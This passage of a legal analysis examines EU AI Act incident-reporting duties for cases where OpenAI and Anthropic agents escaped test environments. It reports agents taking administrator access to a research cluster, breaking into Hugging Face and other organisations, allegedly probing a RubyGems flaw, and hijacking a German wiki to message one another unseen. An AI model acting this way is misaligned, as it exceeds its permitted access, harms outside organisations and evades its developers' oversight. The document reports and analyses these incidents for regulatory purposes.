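A third argument rests on the threat an internal model poses to released ones. Under the Code, a provider's duty to protect its marketed models extends to threats from AI insiders. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. If that access put the weights of a released model at risk, OpenAI may have failed to protect that model, whatever the legal status of the internal one. This argument would not work against Anthropic, whose tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems.

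Anthropic's position depends more on dates. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are commercial models, but the exemption in Article 2(8) would cover a test that took place before their release. Anthropic's account gives dates for only the earliest incidents. A test of Opus 4.7 a week before its launch might be exempt, while the same test a week after launch would not be, even though the harm to the other organisation would be the same.

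### When a developer must report an incident

Commitment 9 of the Code turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
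| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly. The signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, so it cannot wait for proof.

The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part and the signatory's response. The root cause analysis can come later. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident is resolved when the signatory has repaired the harm where possible and taken measures against the related risks.

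The Commission published a form for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases.

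The five-day category has a legal weakness. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not list cybersecurity breaches, and it refers to AI systems, not models. Since the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, a company could argue that a break-in without any of those results is not a serious incident.

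#### The Hugging Face report

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. Counting from that day, the Code required a first report by 25 July and, if the company used the full five days, an update by 22 August. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in an October Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

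The report is only weak evidence that OpenAI accepts the broad reading of the law. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement gave the company a reason to report even if the research model was exempt, and reporting is a small burden compared with the risk of a fine. A breach by an unreleased model alone would be a clearer test of what companies think the law requires.

Reporting on time also would not excuse the missed warnings. The deadline starts only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so it never starts for an incident the developer overlooks. To help prevent this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in media reports and research papers, and to make it easy for outsiders to report them. According to one of its recitals, the relevant information is often scattered and may be gone by the time a company realises what has happened. OpenAI's May observation, for example,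 stayed within one team.

If the duty covered Anthropic's incidents, the first report was due by 29 July, five days after the company had identified all three. The intrusions were up to three months old by then, so a five-day limit does little to ensure prompt reporting when nobody is reading the logs.

#### RubyGems and the German wiki

On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that in May, OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. The Commission confirmed it had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

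The known facts do not establish the headline's claim that OpenAI failed to report the incident as EU rules require. On OpenAI's account, there was no serious harm to report. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack, but a failed attempt would more naturally be a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, but they do not have to file a separate report on each one. A successful intrusion would change this conclusion. Euractiv itself suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

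In the other disputed case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, relaying Reuters, names Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as confirming that a report had arrived. The second account is more specific, and it is probably right that a report exists.

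Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, so a report filed that month could have missed even the 15-day deadline. It is less clear whether any deadline applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. Models that act together in ways their developer did not intend are an obvious warning of loss of control, but Commitment 9 bases its deadlines on the damage done and sets none for a warning without damage.

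### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

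By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January 2027. According to Stanciuc, who summarises the report, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption. Legal experts had questioned in October whether the law covers such incidents.

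This theory would be easiest to defend if the Commission tied it to released models. It could ask, for instance, whether OpenAI considered in its risk assessment for GPT-5.6 Sol that agents might get out of a test environment, and whether it revised the assessment after the warnings in May and June. Timing is also a difficulty, because the break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. A fine might therefore require evidence that a company's failure to assess or control the risk continued after that date.
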